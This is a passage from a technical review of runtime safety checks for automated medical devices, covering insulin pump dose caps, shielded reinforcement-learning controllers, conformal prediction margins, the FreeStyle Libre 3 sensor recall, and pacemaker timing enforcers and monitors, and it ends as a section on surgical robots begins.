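| twiist | Background rate up to a maximum that the user programs; no automatic boluses | After 15 minutes without data, a switch to the user's programmed rates within 30 minutes |
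| iLet | No dose limit that the user can set | Continues on blood glucose readings that the user enters, for up to 72 hours |

A dose cap is the simplest command check. A clearance summary on the website of Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, describes pump software that refuses any background rate above the user's own limit. Such a cap is easy to verify and doesn't depend on a model of the patient, but it also takes no account of the patient's current state. Suppose Omnipod 5 calculates a normal rate of 0.8 units an hour for someone whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit. The cap is then 3.2 units an hour. One hour at the cap delivers 2.4 units more than normal, enough to lower glucose by about 120 mg/dL. The cap is the same whether glucose starts at 300 mg/dL, where that drop would be welcome, or at 130, where it could be disastrous. The cap also depends on the algorithm's own estimate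 of the normal rate, which the system recalculates from total daily insulin at each pod change, so an estimate that drifts too high raises the cap as well.

Other checks take the patient's situation into account. A summary hosted by Innolitics describes a Medtronic algorithm that suspends insulin when glucose is low or likely to become low. A suspension lasts at least 30 minutes and at most two hours, after which delivery resumes automatically. The minimum gives the suspension time to work, and the maximum protects against high glucose. The algorithm runs only when the user is controlling the pump manually.

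Omnipod 5 and MiniMed 780G also react when a dosing pattern goes on for too long. If Omnipod 5 has withheld insulin for a prolonged period, it prompts the user to check their blood glucose and delivers insulin at a steady rate until they clear the alarm. If it has delivered the maximum for a prolonged period, it prompts the user to check the sensor and look for the cause of the high glucose, but continues automated dosing. MiniMed 780G can switch to its steady rate when delivery reaches its upper or lower limit or when the system detects a possible problem with sensor accuracy. These are effectively runtime checks, and an engineer could write each as a temporal-logic rule with a deadline.

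The public documents don't describe a separate monitor, like the one in the 2021 study, that checks each command against thresholds learned for the individual patient. They also don't give false alarm rates for the checks they do describe. The manufacturers may have further unpublished safeguards.

The fallbacks differ most in what happens if sensor readings do not resume. According to the FDA's review of the Omnipod 5 algorithm, automated dosing has a separate "Limited" state, and ADCES says the system never forces the user into manual mode. The t:slim, Mobi and twiist pumps return to rates that the user programmed in advance, which may be out of date. The iLet has no programmed rates, and it stops delivering insulin after 72 hours without a sensor connection. This creates the second of the two hazards, so ADCES advises iLet users to have another way of taking insulin ready.

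## Insulin delivery: unfamiliar patients and faulty glucose sensors

Zhou and colleagues' monitor missed far more hazards in patients whose thresholds it had not learned, and it relied on correct sensor readings. Controllers that learn to dose from data have the same two weaknesses. Engineers cannot read such a controller's rules to see which patients it suits, so they have to test it on patients who were not in its training data.

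### How a controller learns under a safety constraint

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually changes its choices to earn more. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost, for dangerous outcomes. Training then searches for a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation, that solves

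maximise E[Σ γᵗRₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗCₜ] ≤ d.

Rₜ and Cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, γ is a number just below 1 that gives later steps less weight, and d is the limit on cost. A common method maximises the reward minus λ times the cost. The training program raises λ while the cost is above d and lowers it once the cost falls below d.

The expectation E in the constraint averages over the conditions simulated in training, so a policy can satisfy the constraint exactly and still be unsafe for a patient whose body responds differently than in the simulations.

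*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) measures how much safety a policy loses in this way. The simulator covers type 1 diabetes and type 2 diabetes, in which the body still makes some insulin but responds to it weakly. Every five minutes the controller receives 14 quantities, including the sensor reading, the insulin still active from earlier boluses and the time until the next scheduled meal. It then recommends a bolus, some carbohydrate, both or neither, while background insulin stays fixed. In the main experiments the simulated patient always follows the recommendation, so it takes effect without anyone approving it.

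The cost function penalizes low glucose more heavily than high glucose. When glucose is steady, the penalty for a level 10 mg/dL below 70 is 7.5 times the penalty for a level 10 mg/dL above 180.

Kwon and colleagues trained eight algorithms for three conditions (type 1, type 2 with a pump, type 2 without one) and three age groups. Each policy learned from a single virtual patient over 5 million steps, or nearly 48 years of simulated time. The team then ran each policy for seven simulated days on nine other virtual patients, who differed in insulin sensitivity, absorption and other traits that the policy could not observe.

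The targets were a time in range (70 to 180 mg/dL) above 80% and a mean risk index below 5. The index is close to zero at about 112 mg/dL, about 8 at 70 or 180, and about 22 at 50 or 250. Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patients and missed both on the new ones. Their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. For CPO, it fell from 87.3% to 76.7%, a loss of about two and a half hours a day. The eighth, PCPO, had already failed in training, where it kept patients in range only 37% of the time.

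Learning from one patient is a severe test. Kwon and colleagues chose it because data on individual patients are scarce, but a developer could train on many virtual patients, which would probably narrow the gap. The result is strong evidence that meeting a constraint in training doesn't establish safety for other people, but weaker evidence of how large the loss would be for a product trained on a varied population.

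### A shield that forecasts and a shield that follows rules

This study uses a predictive shield. A shield is an enforcer placed around a learned controller. It leaves the policy unchanged but alters the policy's action probabilities just before an action takes effect.

1. If glucose is below 60, it strongly favours rescue carbohydrate, about 15 grams, and penalises every insulin dose. This step needs no forecast.
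2. If glucose is between 60 and 80, it makes no forecasts. Small amounts of noise near the limit had made the shield overreact with repeated snacks, so the team left this zone largely to the policy.
3. If glucose is 80 or higher, it takes the bolus sizes that the policy rates most likely, pairs each with every possible meal size, and forecasts glucose for each pair.
4. It penalises any pair whose forecast falls below 80 or rises above an upper limit set somewhat under 180.

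The forecasts come from a neural network that has learned a set of typical glucose responses. For a new patient, the program finds the weighted mix of these responses that best fits the patient's recent data. Fitting the mix to each patient cut the forecast error by only 1% to 10% compared with using one fixed mix for each type of diabetes.

The penalty makes a dangerous action unlikely but not impossible. The shield subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of the action's probability, depending on the algorithm, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the policy gives 90% to a dangerous dose and 10% to a safe one, a penalty of 5 multiplies the 90% by e⁻⁵ (about 0.0067), which leaves the dangerous dose with a probability of about 6% after rescaling. A penalty of 10 lowers it to about 0.04%.

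Kwon and colleagues compared this with a rule-based shield modelled on the low-glucose suspension in commercial pumps. If glucose is below 70, the shield forces rescue carbohydrate and blocks insulin. If glucose is above 250, it forces a correction bolus, but only if less than 2 units of earlier insulin are still active. If glucose is below 100 and falling, it blocks all boluses.

The table gives results on the unseen patients for two of the better controllers.

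| Controller and condition | Shield | Time in range | Low events | High events | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, type 1 | None | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% | 4.8 |
| | Rule-based | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% | 6.0 |
| | Predictive | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 3.2 |
| PPO-Lag, type 1 | None | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% | 5.5 |
| | Rule-based | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% | 9.4 |
| | Predictive | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 3.9 |
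| CPO, type 2 with pump | None | 82.3% | 8.8% | 2.1% | 4.7 |
| | Rule-based | 78.6% | 3.5% | 8.3% | 6.7 |
| | Predictive | 95.2% | 3.9% | 0.4% | 2.0 |
| PPO-Lag, type 2 with pump | None | 80.1% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 4.9 |
| | Rule-based | 72.6% | 3.7% | 10.4% | 8.2 |
| | Predictive | 93.6% | 3.0% | 1.1% | 2.5 |

(The event percentages and time in range don't add up to 100, and the paper doesn't define what an event is a percentage of, so the event columns are useful only for comparing one shield with another.)

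The predictive shield gave the best time in range and risk index in all four cases. The rule-based shield often made glucose swing. A forced correction could overshoot, the resulting low triggered a forced snack, and glucose climbed again. But in type 1 diabetes, the rule-based shield left fewer low events than the predictive shield with all eight algorithms. Low glucose is more urgent than high glucose, so someone prone to severe lows might reasonably prefer the rule-based shield.

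Kwon and colleagues write that in type 1 diabetes the predictive shield reduced both low and high events for every algorithm, but their tables show high events rising slightly for four of the eight. The predictive shield also includes a fixed rule that discourages all but the smallest boluses whenever glucose is between 70 and 180, and the results don't separate the effect of that rule from that of the forecasts.

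In type 2 patients without a pump, gains were less consistent, and glucose became more variable under some controllers. A shield that chooses among the policy's own proposals also can't make up for a bad policy. PCPO, for example, stayed at about 35% in type 1 patients with or without the shield.

### What the forecasts can guarantee, and what they cost

The 80 mg/dL threshold adds a margin of 10 to the clinical limit of 70. If the forecast never drops below 80 and never exceeds the true value by more than 10, true glucose stays at or above 70. So if forecasts stay within that margin with probability 1 − α, an action that passes the check avoids low glucose over the forecast period with at least that probability.

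The team set the margin at 10 mg/dL, roughly twice the typical forecast error of 4.4 mg/dL. In a separate test on unseen patients, the average error was 13 mg/dL for adults with type 1 diabetes, 16 for adolescents and 30 for children. These averages include forecasts that were too low, which are harmless for this purpose, but a margin of 10 can't cover most errors when the average is 30. The shield still helped in simulation, and those results are better evidence for it than the theorem is.

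Predictive shielding raised the runtime under the paper's evaluation protocol from roughly 2–11 seconds to 84–434 seconds, depending on the algorithm. The rule-based shield took 25 to 34 seconds. All these times come from servers without graphics processors. If each runtime covers at least one seven-day run of 2,016 decisions, the slowest case took at most about a fifth of a second per decision, and decisions are five minutes apart. The study did not test whether a pump's small processor and battery could handle the computation.

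For the seven working controllers, the predictive shield intervened in 28% to 34% of decisions. At that rate it is practically a second controller and needs to be tested as thoroughly as the controller it shields.

### Conformal prediction

Setting a margin by doubling the average error relies on a guess about how often larger errors occur. Conformal prediction instead calculates the margin from past errors. Suppose a developer has 99 earlier forecasts, along with the glucose values that followed, and wants a lower bound that holds 90% of the time. They subtract the true value from each forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too high. They then sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest and take the one at rank (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that error is 14 mg/dL, the margin is 14. With a limit of 70, a dose with a forecast of 90 passes because its lower bound is 76, but a dose with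 a forecast of 80 fails because its lower bound is 66.

This works with any forecaster and any distribution of errors, but it requires exchangeability, meaning that the new case is like one more draw from the same pool as the 99. The new case's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted order, so it has a 90% chance of being at or below the 90th place.

Suppose the next patient is more sensitive to insulin, and every forecast is a further 8 mg/dL too high. The margin of 14 mg/dL then covers only errors that would have been 6 mg/dL or less in the original population. If 70 of the 99 past errors were that small, coverage falls to about 71%, although the display still shows 90%. The lower bound fails in about 29% of cases, almost three times the stated 10%.

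The 90% is an average across patients, even when the population does not change. If nine patients had 95% coverage and one had 45%, the average would still be 90%, but for the tenth patient the bound would fail more often than it held.

One remedy is to adjust the margin during use. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, describe the standard method, which keeps a working error rate αₖ and updates it after every forecast:

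αₖ₊₁ = αₖ + γ(α − eₖ).

Here α is the target miss rate, γ is now the size of each adjustment, and eₖ is 1 if the true value fell outside the interval (a miss) and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.05, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.045, which widens the next interval, and each success raises it by 0.005. Over a long run, the share of misses approaches the target even if conditions shift.

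A good long-run average does little to protect a patient if the misses are concentrated in the first hours. The rule also responds the same way to a miss of 2 mg/dL as to a miss of 40 mg/dL. Wu and colleagues replace eₖ with a loss that grows with the severity of the violation, so a dangerous miss widens the interval much more than a minor one. Their work concerns control systems in general, and they did not test it on patients.

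### Screening doses in TSODE

*Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) builds conformal prediction into an insulin controller called TSODE. Every three minutes, the controller proposes a bolus from 0 to 3 units, in steps of 0.2, based on its record of how well each dose has worked at similar glucose levels and trends. A neural network then forecasts glucose over the next 30 minutes under that dose.

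The dose must pass two tests with a stated probability, using margins based on past forecast errors. The average forecast glucose, weighted toward the nearest minutes, must stay above a limit, and glucose must not fall too steeply. If the dose fails, the program repeatedly halves the range between zero and the proposed dose to find the largest dose that passes. If none passes, it gives no bolus. Fixed limits on active insulin and late-night dosing also apply.

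A thirty-minute forecast is short for insulin, which keeps lowering glucose for several hours. TSODE also skips the forecast test when glucose is high and rising, as it typically is after a meal, when large boluses are most likely. Only the fixed limits protect against an overdose then.

Liu and colleagues tested TSODE on virtual adults who ate the same four meals at the same times every day. Averaged over the patients, TSODE kept glucose in range 83.75% of the time and below 70 for 8.83%, according to the results table and the conclusion (the abstract gives 87.9% in range). A conventional feedback controller kept it in range 77.6% of the time and below 70 for 21.8%. TSODE did clearly better, but 8.83% is more than two hours a day, over twice the usual clinical limit of 4%. The study didn't run TSODE without its conformal test, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from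 that test.

There is even less evidence on unfamiliar patients. The team trained the controller on adults 1 and 2 and tested it on adult 5, reporting 88.9% in range and 3.8% below 70. The figures given there for the competing methods match the table's entries for adult 1, not adult 5. Even if the numbers are right, one new patient is too few to show that the screening works for others.

All these methods, including the adaptive one, check forecasts against later sensor readings, so if the sensor is wrong, they calibrate to the wrong values.

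### The FreeStyle Libre 3 correction

On 24 November, Abbott (2025) announced that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors could give falsely low readings. The company traced the fault to one of several production lines and said it had fixed the cause. About 3 million sensors from that line had gone to the United States, and Abbott estimated that about half had already been used or had expired.

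A falsely low reading can lead people to eat carbohydrate they don't need, or to skip or delay insulin. Abbott had received reports of 736 severe adverse events worldwide (57 in the United States) and seven deaths (none in the United States), which it described as potentially associated with the fault. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists 860 serious injuries and seven deaths as of 7 January 2026. On 4 February the agency put the recall in Class I, its most serious category.

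Such counts can't give a rate of harm because they depend on users and clinicians connecting an injury with the sensor and reporting it. A report also doesn't prove that the sensor caused the injury.

Abbott's public statement says the company discovered the problem through internal testing. Its *Urgent Medical Device Correction*, a page for customers, says the discovery came from product monitoring, after users reported falsely low readings. Both accounts can be true if the complaints prompted the tests. In that case, the faulty sensors had passed the factory's checks, and the people wearing them noticed the problem first. Neither the public statement nor the FDA notice gives the date of the first complaint.

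Libre 3 Plus also sends readings to automated insulin pumps, and Abbott lists the iLet and Omnipod 5 among the compatible systems. If a reading is falsely low, a pump can cut insulin without any decision by the user. The FDA notice's only advice specific to connected pumps is to check the pump's manual for how to find the sensor's serial number, and Abbott's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives pump users the same answer. Otherwise, all users were told to check the serial number, stop using an affected sensor at once, and rely on a blood glucose meter when readings don't match symptoms or expectations.

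The year before, Abbott had recalled Libre 3 sensors with the opposite fault. They could give falsely high glucose readings, which could lead an automated pump to deliver an overdose of insulin. epocrates' *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled due to risk of incorrect high glucose* (2024) reports two injuries and no deaths.

### Why the monitor misses the fault too

Suppose a sensor reads 90 mg/dL too low and the controller's target is 110 mg/dL. The controller adjusts insulin until the reading settles near 110, which leaves true glucose near 200. A monitor that receives the same readings detects no violations, and the user's weekly report shows excellent control.

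A shield can add to the harm. If true glucose is 149 mg/dL and the same sensor reads 59, the rule-based shield forces the patient to take rescue carbohydrate, and the predictive shield strongly favours it. Kwon and colleagues simulated sensor noise, dropouts and a slow drift of up to 10% either way, but a 10% error at 149 mg/dL is only 15 mg/dL, compared with 90 mg/dL in this example.

Sharing a sensor also means that multiplying the controller's and monitor's failure rates underestimates the risk. If the controller issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 decisions and the monitor independently misses one in 100 of those, one decision in 100,000 does harm. If a sensor fault that defeats both is present in one decision in 10,000, the total rises to about 11 in 100,000, nearly all of it due to the sensor. Cutting the monitor's miss rate tenfold would reduce the total only to about 10 in 100,000.

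Plausibility checks flag readings that a body could not produce, such as a jump of 80 mg/dL in five minutes or exactly the same value for an hour. They need no extra hardware and catch broken or disconnected sensors. They miss a sensor that consistently reads 90 mg/dL too low, because its readings still rise and fall normally.

A stronger check compares the readings with the expected effects of insulin and meals. If a pump has withheld insulin for two hours, the user has eaten, and the reading is still 60 mg/dL, the sensor is suspect. But the patient may instead have become more sensitive to insulin, for example after exercise. A more sensitive patient needs less insulin, while a patient with a faulty sensor may need more. A forecaster that adapts to each patient's recent readings can make the two cases harder to distinguish by learning a constant sensor error as if it were part of the patient's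 physiology.

To distinguish an unfamiliar patient from a faulty sensor, the system needs a glucose measurement from a source other than the sensor, such as a fingerstick. The MiniMed 780G can prompt the user for a fingerstick reading when it detects that its sensor may be inaccurate, according to ADCES. The iLet also accepts fingerstick values, but Stony Brook Medicine describes this feature as a response to lost communication with the sensor, so a sensor that keeps sending plausible but false values would not trigger it.

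A second sensor would show when the two readings differ, but not which one is wrong. Two sensors from the same faulty production line could also give similar wrong readings, so the second should come from a different lot or, better, a different manufacturer. Routine fingersticks are cheaper. With one a day, a large, steady error would go unnoticed for at most about a day, instead of the roughly two weeks that a sensor lasts, but many people wear a sensor to avoid fingersticks.

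## Pacemakers: correcting unsafe signals inside an implant

At every heartbeat, a pacemaker determines on its own whether to send an electrical pulse, which happens 86,400 times a day at 60 beats a minute. There is only a fraction of a second to check each decision, whereas an insulin pump issues a command every five minutes, leaving time to check it and sometimes to ask the patient. An alarm that sounds after a dangerous pulse has reached the heart is of little use.

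### Five timing rules

The heart's two upper chambers, the atria, contract first and help fill the two lower chambers, the ventricles, which then pump blood to the lungs and the rest of the body. A dual-chamber pacemaker has one lead in the right atrium and one in the right ventricle. Each lead senses natural beats and can deliver a pulse, called a pace, to make its chamber contract. The timing logic therefore works with four yes-or-no signals, one for a sensed beat and one for a pace in each of these two chambers.

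*Runtime Enforcement of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, 2017) uses five rules for these signals. A beat can be natural or paced.

- The device never paces the atrium and the ventricle at the same moment.
- A ventricular beat follows each atrial beat within a set delay.
- An atrial beat follows each ventricular beat within a set time.
- Ventricular beats are at least a minimum interval apart.
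- Ventricular beats are at most a maximum interval apart.

The minimum interval prevents pacing so fast that the ventricles can't fill, and the maximum keeps the heart rate from falling too low. Doctors program the values for each patient, and an ordinary pacemaker already has timers to enforce them. A separate check is meant for when those timers fail or someone has tampered with them.

### A monitor that only sounds an alarm

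In *Security of Pacemakers using Runtime Verification*, Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues proposed a wearable monitor after the FDA recalled about 465,000 pacemakers that were vulnerable to hacking. The monitor would read the patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity taken from the skin, and sound an alarm if the heartbeats broke one of the five rules. It would have no connection to the pacemaker, so an attacker who reprogrammed the implant couldn't silence the alarm.

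The team tested the wearable's software without building the device, using a half-hour ECG from one 63-year-old man at rest, to which they had added artificial atrial pacing pulses. Checking two heartbeats took about 212 ms on an ordinary computer, fast enough to keep up with a resting heart. The team acknowledged that the software would not detect beats correctly during exercise.

Even a perfect monitor that only observes the pacemaker could only report a pace that came too early. To stop the pace, the monitor has to sit between the pacemaker and the heart.

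### How the enforcer works

The enforcer in the 2017 paper corrects signals in both directions, whereas the shields around learned insulin controllers change only the controller's output. It divides time into short steps called ticks. In each tick:

1. The enforcer reads the signals from the heart. If they would make a violation unavoidable, it changes them before passing them on.
2. The pacemaker runs once and produces its commands.
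3. If the rule can still hold after those commands, the enforcer passes them on unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes commands that the rule allows.
4. It releases the result and updates its clocks.

The enforcer treats the pacemaker as a black box and needs no access to its code.

Suppose the device must not pace the ventricle within 500 ms of the last ventricular beat, and a ventricular beat must occur at least every 1,000 ms. These limits correspond to 120 and 60 beats a minute. Suppose also that the patient's heart produces no natural beats.

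| Time since last beat | Pacemaker's command | Command after the enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| 400 ms | Pace | No pace: too early |
| 700 ms | No pace | No pace |
| 1,000 ms | No pace | Pace: the deadline has arrived |
| 850 ms (next cycle) | Pace | Pace |

The enforcer must respond within the same tick, so it can't delay a pace requested at 400 ms until 500 ms. Unless the pacemaker sends another request, the heart isn't paced until 1,000 ms. An ordinary pacemaker's own timer only delays an early ventricular pace until the minimum interval has passed.

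### Soundness and transparency

Soundness means that the corrected output always satisfies the rule. Before a deadline passes, the formal definition requires only that the output can still satisfy it. At 700 ms without a beat, for example, the rule has not been broken, and a pace at 1,000 ms will satisfy it.

Transparency means that the enforcer leaves a correct output alone, as it does at 700 and 850 ms in the table. Soundness alone isn't enough. An enforcer that ignored the pacemaker and paced 800 ms after every beat would be sound, but it would lose the pacemaker's adjustments to the patient, such as speeding up during exercise.

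Transparency also limits the protection. A faulty pacemaker that always paces every 501 ms keeps a sleeping patient's heart at almost 120 beats a minute, but transparency requires the enforcer to let every pace through.

Soundness covers only the rules that engineers have given the enforcer. If several commands satisfy those rules, the basic algorithm picks one at random. For example, if it enforces only the maximum interval, at 1,000 ms it could pace the ventricle alone or pace both chambers at once. Both options keep that rule, but pacing both chambers at once breaks another of the five. Engineers can prevent this by enforcing the rules together. Pinisetty and colleagues also define a variant that changes as few signals as possible.

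### Rules that cannot be enforced

An enforcer needs an allowed action in every state it can reach. If the minimum interval were 500 ms and the maximum 400 ms, then pacing at 400 ms would violate the minimum, and withholding the pace would violate the maximum. Pinisetty and colleagues prove the general condition that every reachable state not already in violation must have some continuation leading to a state that satisfies the rule.

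Sensible rules can also conflict when combined. Suppose a ventricular beat must follow each atrial beat within 150 ms, and the minimum interval between ventricular beats is still 500 ms. If an atrial beat occurs 200 ms after a ventricular one, the next ventricular beat is due by 350 ms but forbidden until 500 ms. The enforcer can avoid this conflict only by acting earlier and hiding the atrial beat from the pacemaker. Ordinary pacemakers similarly use a timer to ignore atrial signals for a short period after each ventricular beat. Pinisetty and colleagues leave priorities between rules to future work.

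The minimum-interval rule in the 2017 paper covers natural beats as well as paces, but no enforcer can stop a heart from producing an extra beat 250 ms after the last one. If the enforcer deletes that beat's signal to satisfy the rule, the beat has still happened, but the enforcer's clock keeps running from the older one. It will then allow a pace at 500 ms, only 250 ms after the extra beat, when the ventricle is still recovering and a pulse can set off a dangerous rhythm. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, a talk by Roop (2021) about the same line of work, gives an example with a safer rule, which restricts only paces and counts from the last beat, natural or paced. The 500 ms rule in the table follows that version.

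### What the experiments measured

Pinisetty and colleagues wrote software that generates an enforcer from a rule. They ran the generated enforcers with a basic pacemaker program and a simulated heart on an 800 MHz processor, for 100 seconds of simulated time in 1 ms ticks.

| Rules enforced | Added running time, detailed heart model | Added running time, simple heart model |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 0.7% to 1.4% | 6.6% to 10.1% |
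| Both rules linking atrial and ventricular beats | 4.6% | 25.0% |

The percentages depend heavily on how long it takes to simulate the heart, which an implant doesn't have to do. The absolute time is more informative, and it was at most about 2.4 microseconds per tick, or roughly 1,900 processor cycles. Implants use much slower processors to save power, and at 1 MHz those cycles would take about 1.9 ms, which is longer than the tick.

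Counting in ticks also makes the enforcer's clocks slightly inaccurate, but always by less than one tick. The slowest tick the team found in random testing took 0.583 ms, and they assumed 1 ms to be safe. Pacemaker specifications tolerate errors of 5 ms either way, so this is a minor problem. It would be worse in a system that samples slowly. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) presents an enforcer that predicts how quantities change between ticks and can insert a command at any moment. The team didn't apply it to a pacemaker, but in their cruise-control example, with ticks one second apart, it inserted a command at 5.22 seconds.

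The 2017 experiments tested speed. The paper proves that the algorithm is sound and transparent, but it reports no run in which the enforcer protected a simulated patient from a faulty pacemaker.

### Moving the enforcer into hardware

An enforcer can change any signal, so a faulty enforcer could block every pacing pulse. Roop calls this potentially catastrophic and argues for building the enforcer as a separate circuit, because a circuit is easier to analyse than software and harder to alter. *Securing implantable medical devices with runtime enforcement hardware*, published in 2019, proposes custom hardware for individual patients.

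Roop's group compiled the five rules into a design for a small programmable chip and used a model checker to confirm that no combination of state and input could lead to a violation. The check took 0.08 seconds for a compact version of the rules and 12.6 seconds for a direct combination of all five. This is a good use of proof because the enforcer is far smaller than the pacemaker software it guards. The compact version would delay signals by about 0.2 microseconds at the chip's top speed, or 20 microseconds at the slow clock rate the group assumed for saving power.

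The power estimate is less encouraging, at about 0.07 milliwatts for the compact version running at the slow rate. The enforcer alone would drain a pacemaker battery that stores 1 ampere-hour at 2.8 volts in about four and a half years, whereas patients expect a pacemaker to last around ten. The estimate came from design software using pessimistic assumptions, and a custom chip would probably need much less power. But the estimate covers only the power used in switching signals, not what the chip draws when idle.

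Roop also argues that the whole system's failure rate equals the enforcer's, since the enforcer takes over whenever the pacemaker fails. That holds only for failures that break one of the rules. All five rules count a pace command as a beat, so if the pulse is too weak to make the ventricle contract, or the lead has broken, the signals look correct even though the heart is not beating.

### Monitors written as equations over streams

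Engineers can also describe a monitor as a set of equations. Users of StreamLAB, a monitoring framework from Saarland University, write specifications in a language called RTLola. Each sensor supplies an input stream, a sequence of values over time. Equations turn the inputs into output streams, such as running averages, and triggers raise an alarm when a condition on the streams holds.

In *On the Similarities of Aircraft and Humans*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues sketch a monitor for a brain implant that detects epileptic seizures and responds with electrical stimulation. One equation uses the third derivative of the brain signal to measure how abruptly the signal is changing. Two others average that quantity over the last 2,000 seconds and the last 2 ms. A short average well above the long one may mean a seizure is starting, and a trigger fires if the implant hasn't recognised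 it. Another trigger fires if the implant has recognised a seizure within the last 5 ms but hasn't stimulated within the last 3 ms.

That last trigger is too strict as written. If the implant detects a seizure and stimulates 2 ms later, the check at 1 ms will already have raised an alarm. Baumeister and colleagues call the specification significantly simplified, and a real one would have to allow time for the implant to respond.

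An implant can't add memory when a monitor runs out, so RTLola restricts what users can write in a specification. These restrictions let software calculate an upper limit on the monitor's memory before the monitor runs. At 1,000 readings a second, the 2,000-second average covers 2 million readings, which would take 16 megabytes to store at 8 bytes each. But the specification updates the average only every 10 seconds, so a monitor can keep just a sum and a count for each 10-second block. Those 400 numbers take about 3 kilobytes, and that amount doesn't grow as the monitor runs.

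With limits like this, StreamLAB can compile a specification onto a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. StreamLAB took about 3 microseconds to process each event on a general-purpose computer. The case studies were in aviation, where the German Aerospace Center had applied StreamLAB to drones. Baumeister and colleagues suggest medical implants as a possible use for discussion and report no test on one.

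### How sensor noise changes a verdict

A pacemaker must decide whether an electrical signal is a heartbeat. Suppose it counts any peak above 2.0 mV, and its readings can be off by 0.3 mV either way. A natural beat with a true peak of 2.2 mV could read as 1.9 mV and go uncounted, and the enforcer might then pace a heart that has just beaten. The opposite error is worse for someone who depends on the device. If electrical noise from a chest muscle reads as 2.1 mV every 900 ms, both the pacemaker and the enforcer treat it as a steady heartbeat and withhold pacing, although the output is still sound according to the recorded signals.

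In *Robust Monitoring for Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Finkbeiner, Keller and colleagues (2021) study how much small measurement errors can change a monitor's decision. They call a monitor robust if such errors make little difference. This differs from robustness in the sense of the margin by which a trace satisfies a requirement. They argue that this analysis scales badly to large learned controllers but is feasible for a monitor, which is much simpler.

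*Robust Monitoring of Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, a related thesis by Schmidt, presents algorithms for RTLola based on symbolic execution and constraint programming. Symbolic execution runs the equations with unknown errors in place of fixed numbers. A constraint solver can then search for errors within the sensor's stated limits that would change the result. In the heartbeat example, a true peak between 1.7 and 2.3 millivolts could be measured as above or below the threshold, while a peak above 2.3 always counts. Engineers can use such a range to move the threshold or choose a better sensor.

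Some equations also amplify noise. A third derivative calculated from four successive readings a, b, c and d is proportional to d − 3c + 3b − a. If each reading can be off by 1 unit, the result can be off by 8, so the seizure monitor's measure of abrupt change is particularly sensitive to noise. Finkbeiner and colleagues describe their analysis as ongoing research. The analysis covers only errors within the assumed limits, so a broken lead could still make the monitor fail. The proposed wearable can't intervene, but it has an advantage here because its ECG electrodes are independent of the pacemaker's leads.

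### Proving the software correct before implantation

Manufacturers could instead try to remove the faults before the device reaches a patient. Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues (September 2026), in *The Future of Safety for SaMD*, argue for mathematical proof of the software in artificial organs, a category in which they include pacemaker firmware and insulin pumps. The chief executive and other staff of Runtime Verification, a verification company, co-wrote the paper and have a commercial interest in its conclusion. The paper reports no new experiment and doesn't estimate what the proofs would cost.

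Under their proposal, engineers state what each unit of code requires and guarantees, and a tool proves that the guarantee holds for every permitted input. If someone had specified the right property, proof could find faults that an enforcer would miss because they break none of the five timing rules. One such fault is an arithmetic overflow that makes every pulse too weak.

The examples come from other industries. The developers of the software for driverless trains on Line 14 of the Paris Métro replaced unit testing with proof and report no faults since the line opened in 1998. Formal analysis found five timing faults in the control software of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe before launch, but it evidently didn't cover everything, because faults of the same kind later interrupted the probe's operations in flight.

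Malhotra and colleagues list three gaps that remain after a proof, although they say in places that proof leaves nothing to chance. The gaps are properties that nobody thought to state, assumptions about hardware and surroundings, and differences between a model and the actual code. They propose monitoring the assumptions at runtime. In a pacemaker, the hardest assumptions concern the heart. Pinisetty and colleagues cite work in which a model checker could handle a simulated conduction system of at most 16 cells, while the detailed heart model in their own experiments had 33 nodes. A real heart also changes over the years a patient has the device. An enforcer's main advantage over a proof about the heart and pacemaker together is that it can enforce its timing rules without a model of the heart.

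None of this research names a marketed implant that contains such an enforcer. Manufacturers may have similar checks that they haven't published. The pacemaker studies used simulated hearts, recorded ECGs and chip-design software, so there is no evidence yet of how often an enforcer would prevent or cause harm in patients.

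## Surgical robots and connected operating-room devices: checking the steps of an operation

Most surgical robots on sale are remote-controlled. A surgeon at a console moves a pair of hand controls, and the robot makes smaller versions of the same movements with instruments inside the patient. Because the surgeon commands every movement, these robots are not autonomous medical systems. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a 2026 review, classes most commercial systems as Level 0, meaning no autonomy. Alemzadeh's *Context-Aware Runtime Safety Assurance in Medical Human-Cyber-Physical Systems* uses a different scale and places these robots one level below automated insulin pumps.

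Surgical robots that have learned to operate autonomously are mostly research systems. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a systematic review covering studies up to March 2026, found the evidence scattered among simulations, demonstrations of particular tasks and a few clinical studies.

### Eight pig gallbladders

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that carried out part of a gallbladder removal without human help. The robot had to put clips on the two tubes attached to the gallbladder, a bile duct and an artery, and then cut each tube between its clips. *ImitateCholec* describes a dataset for this phase of the operation, which it divides into 17 tasks. The dataset contains over 18,000 demonstrations from 34 operations on organs from dead pigs.

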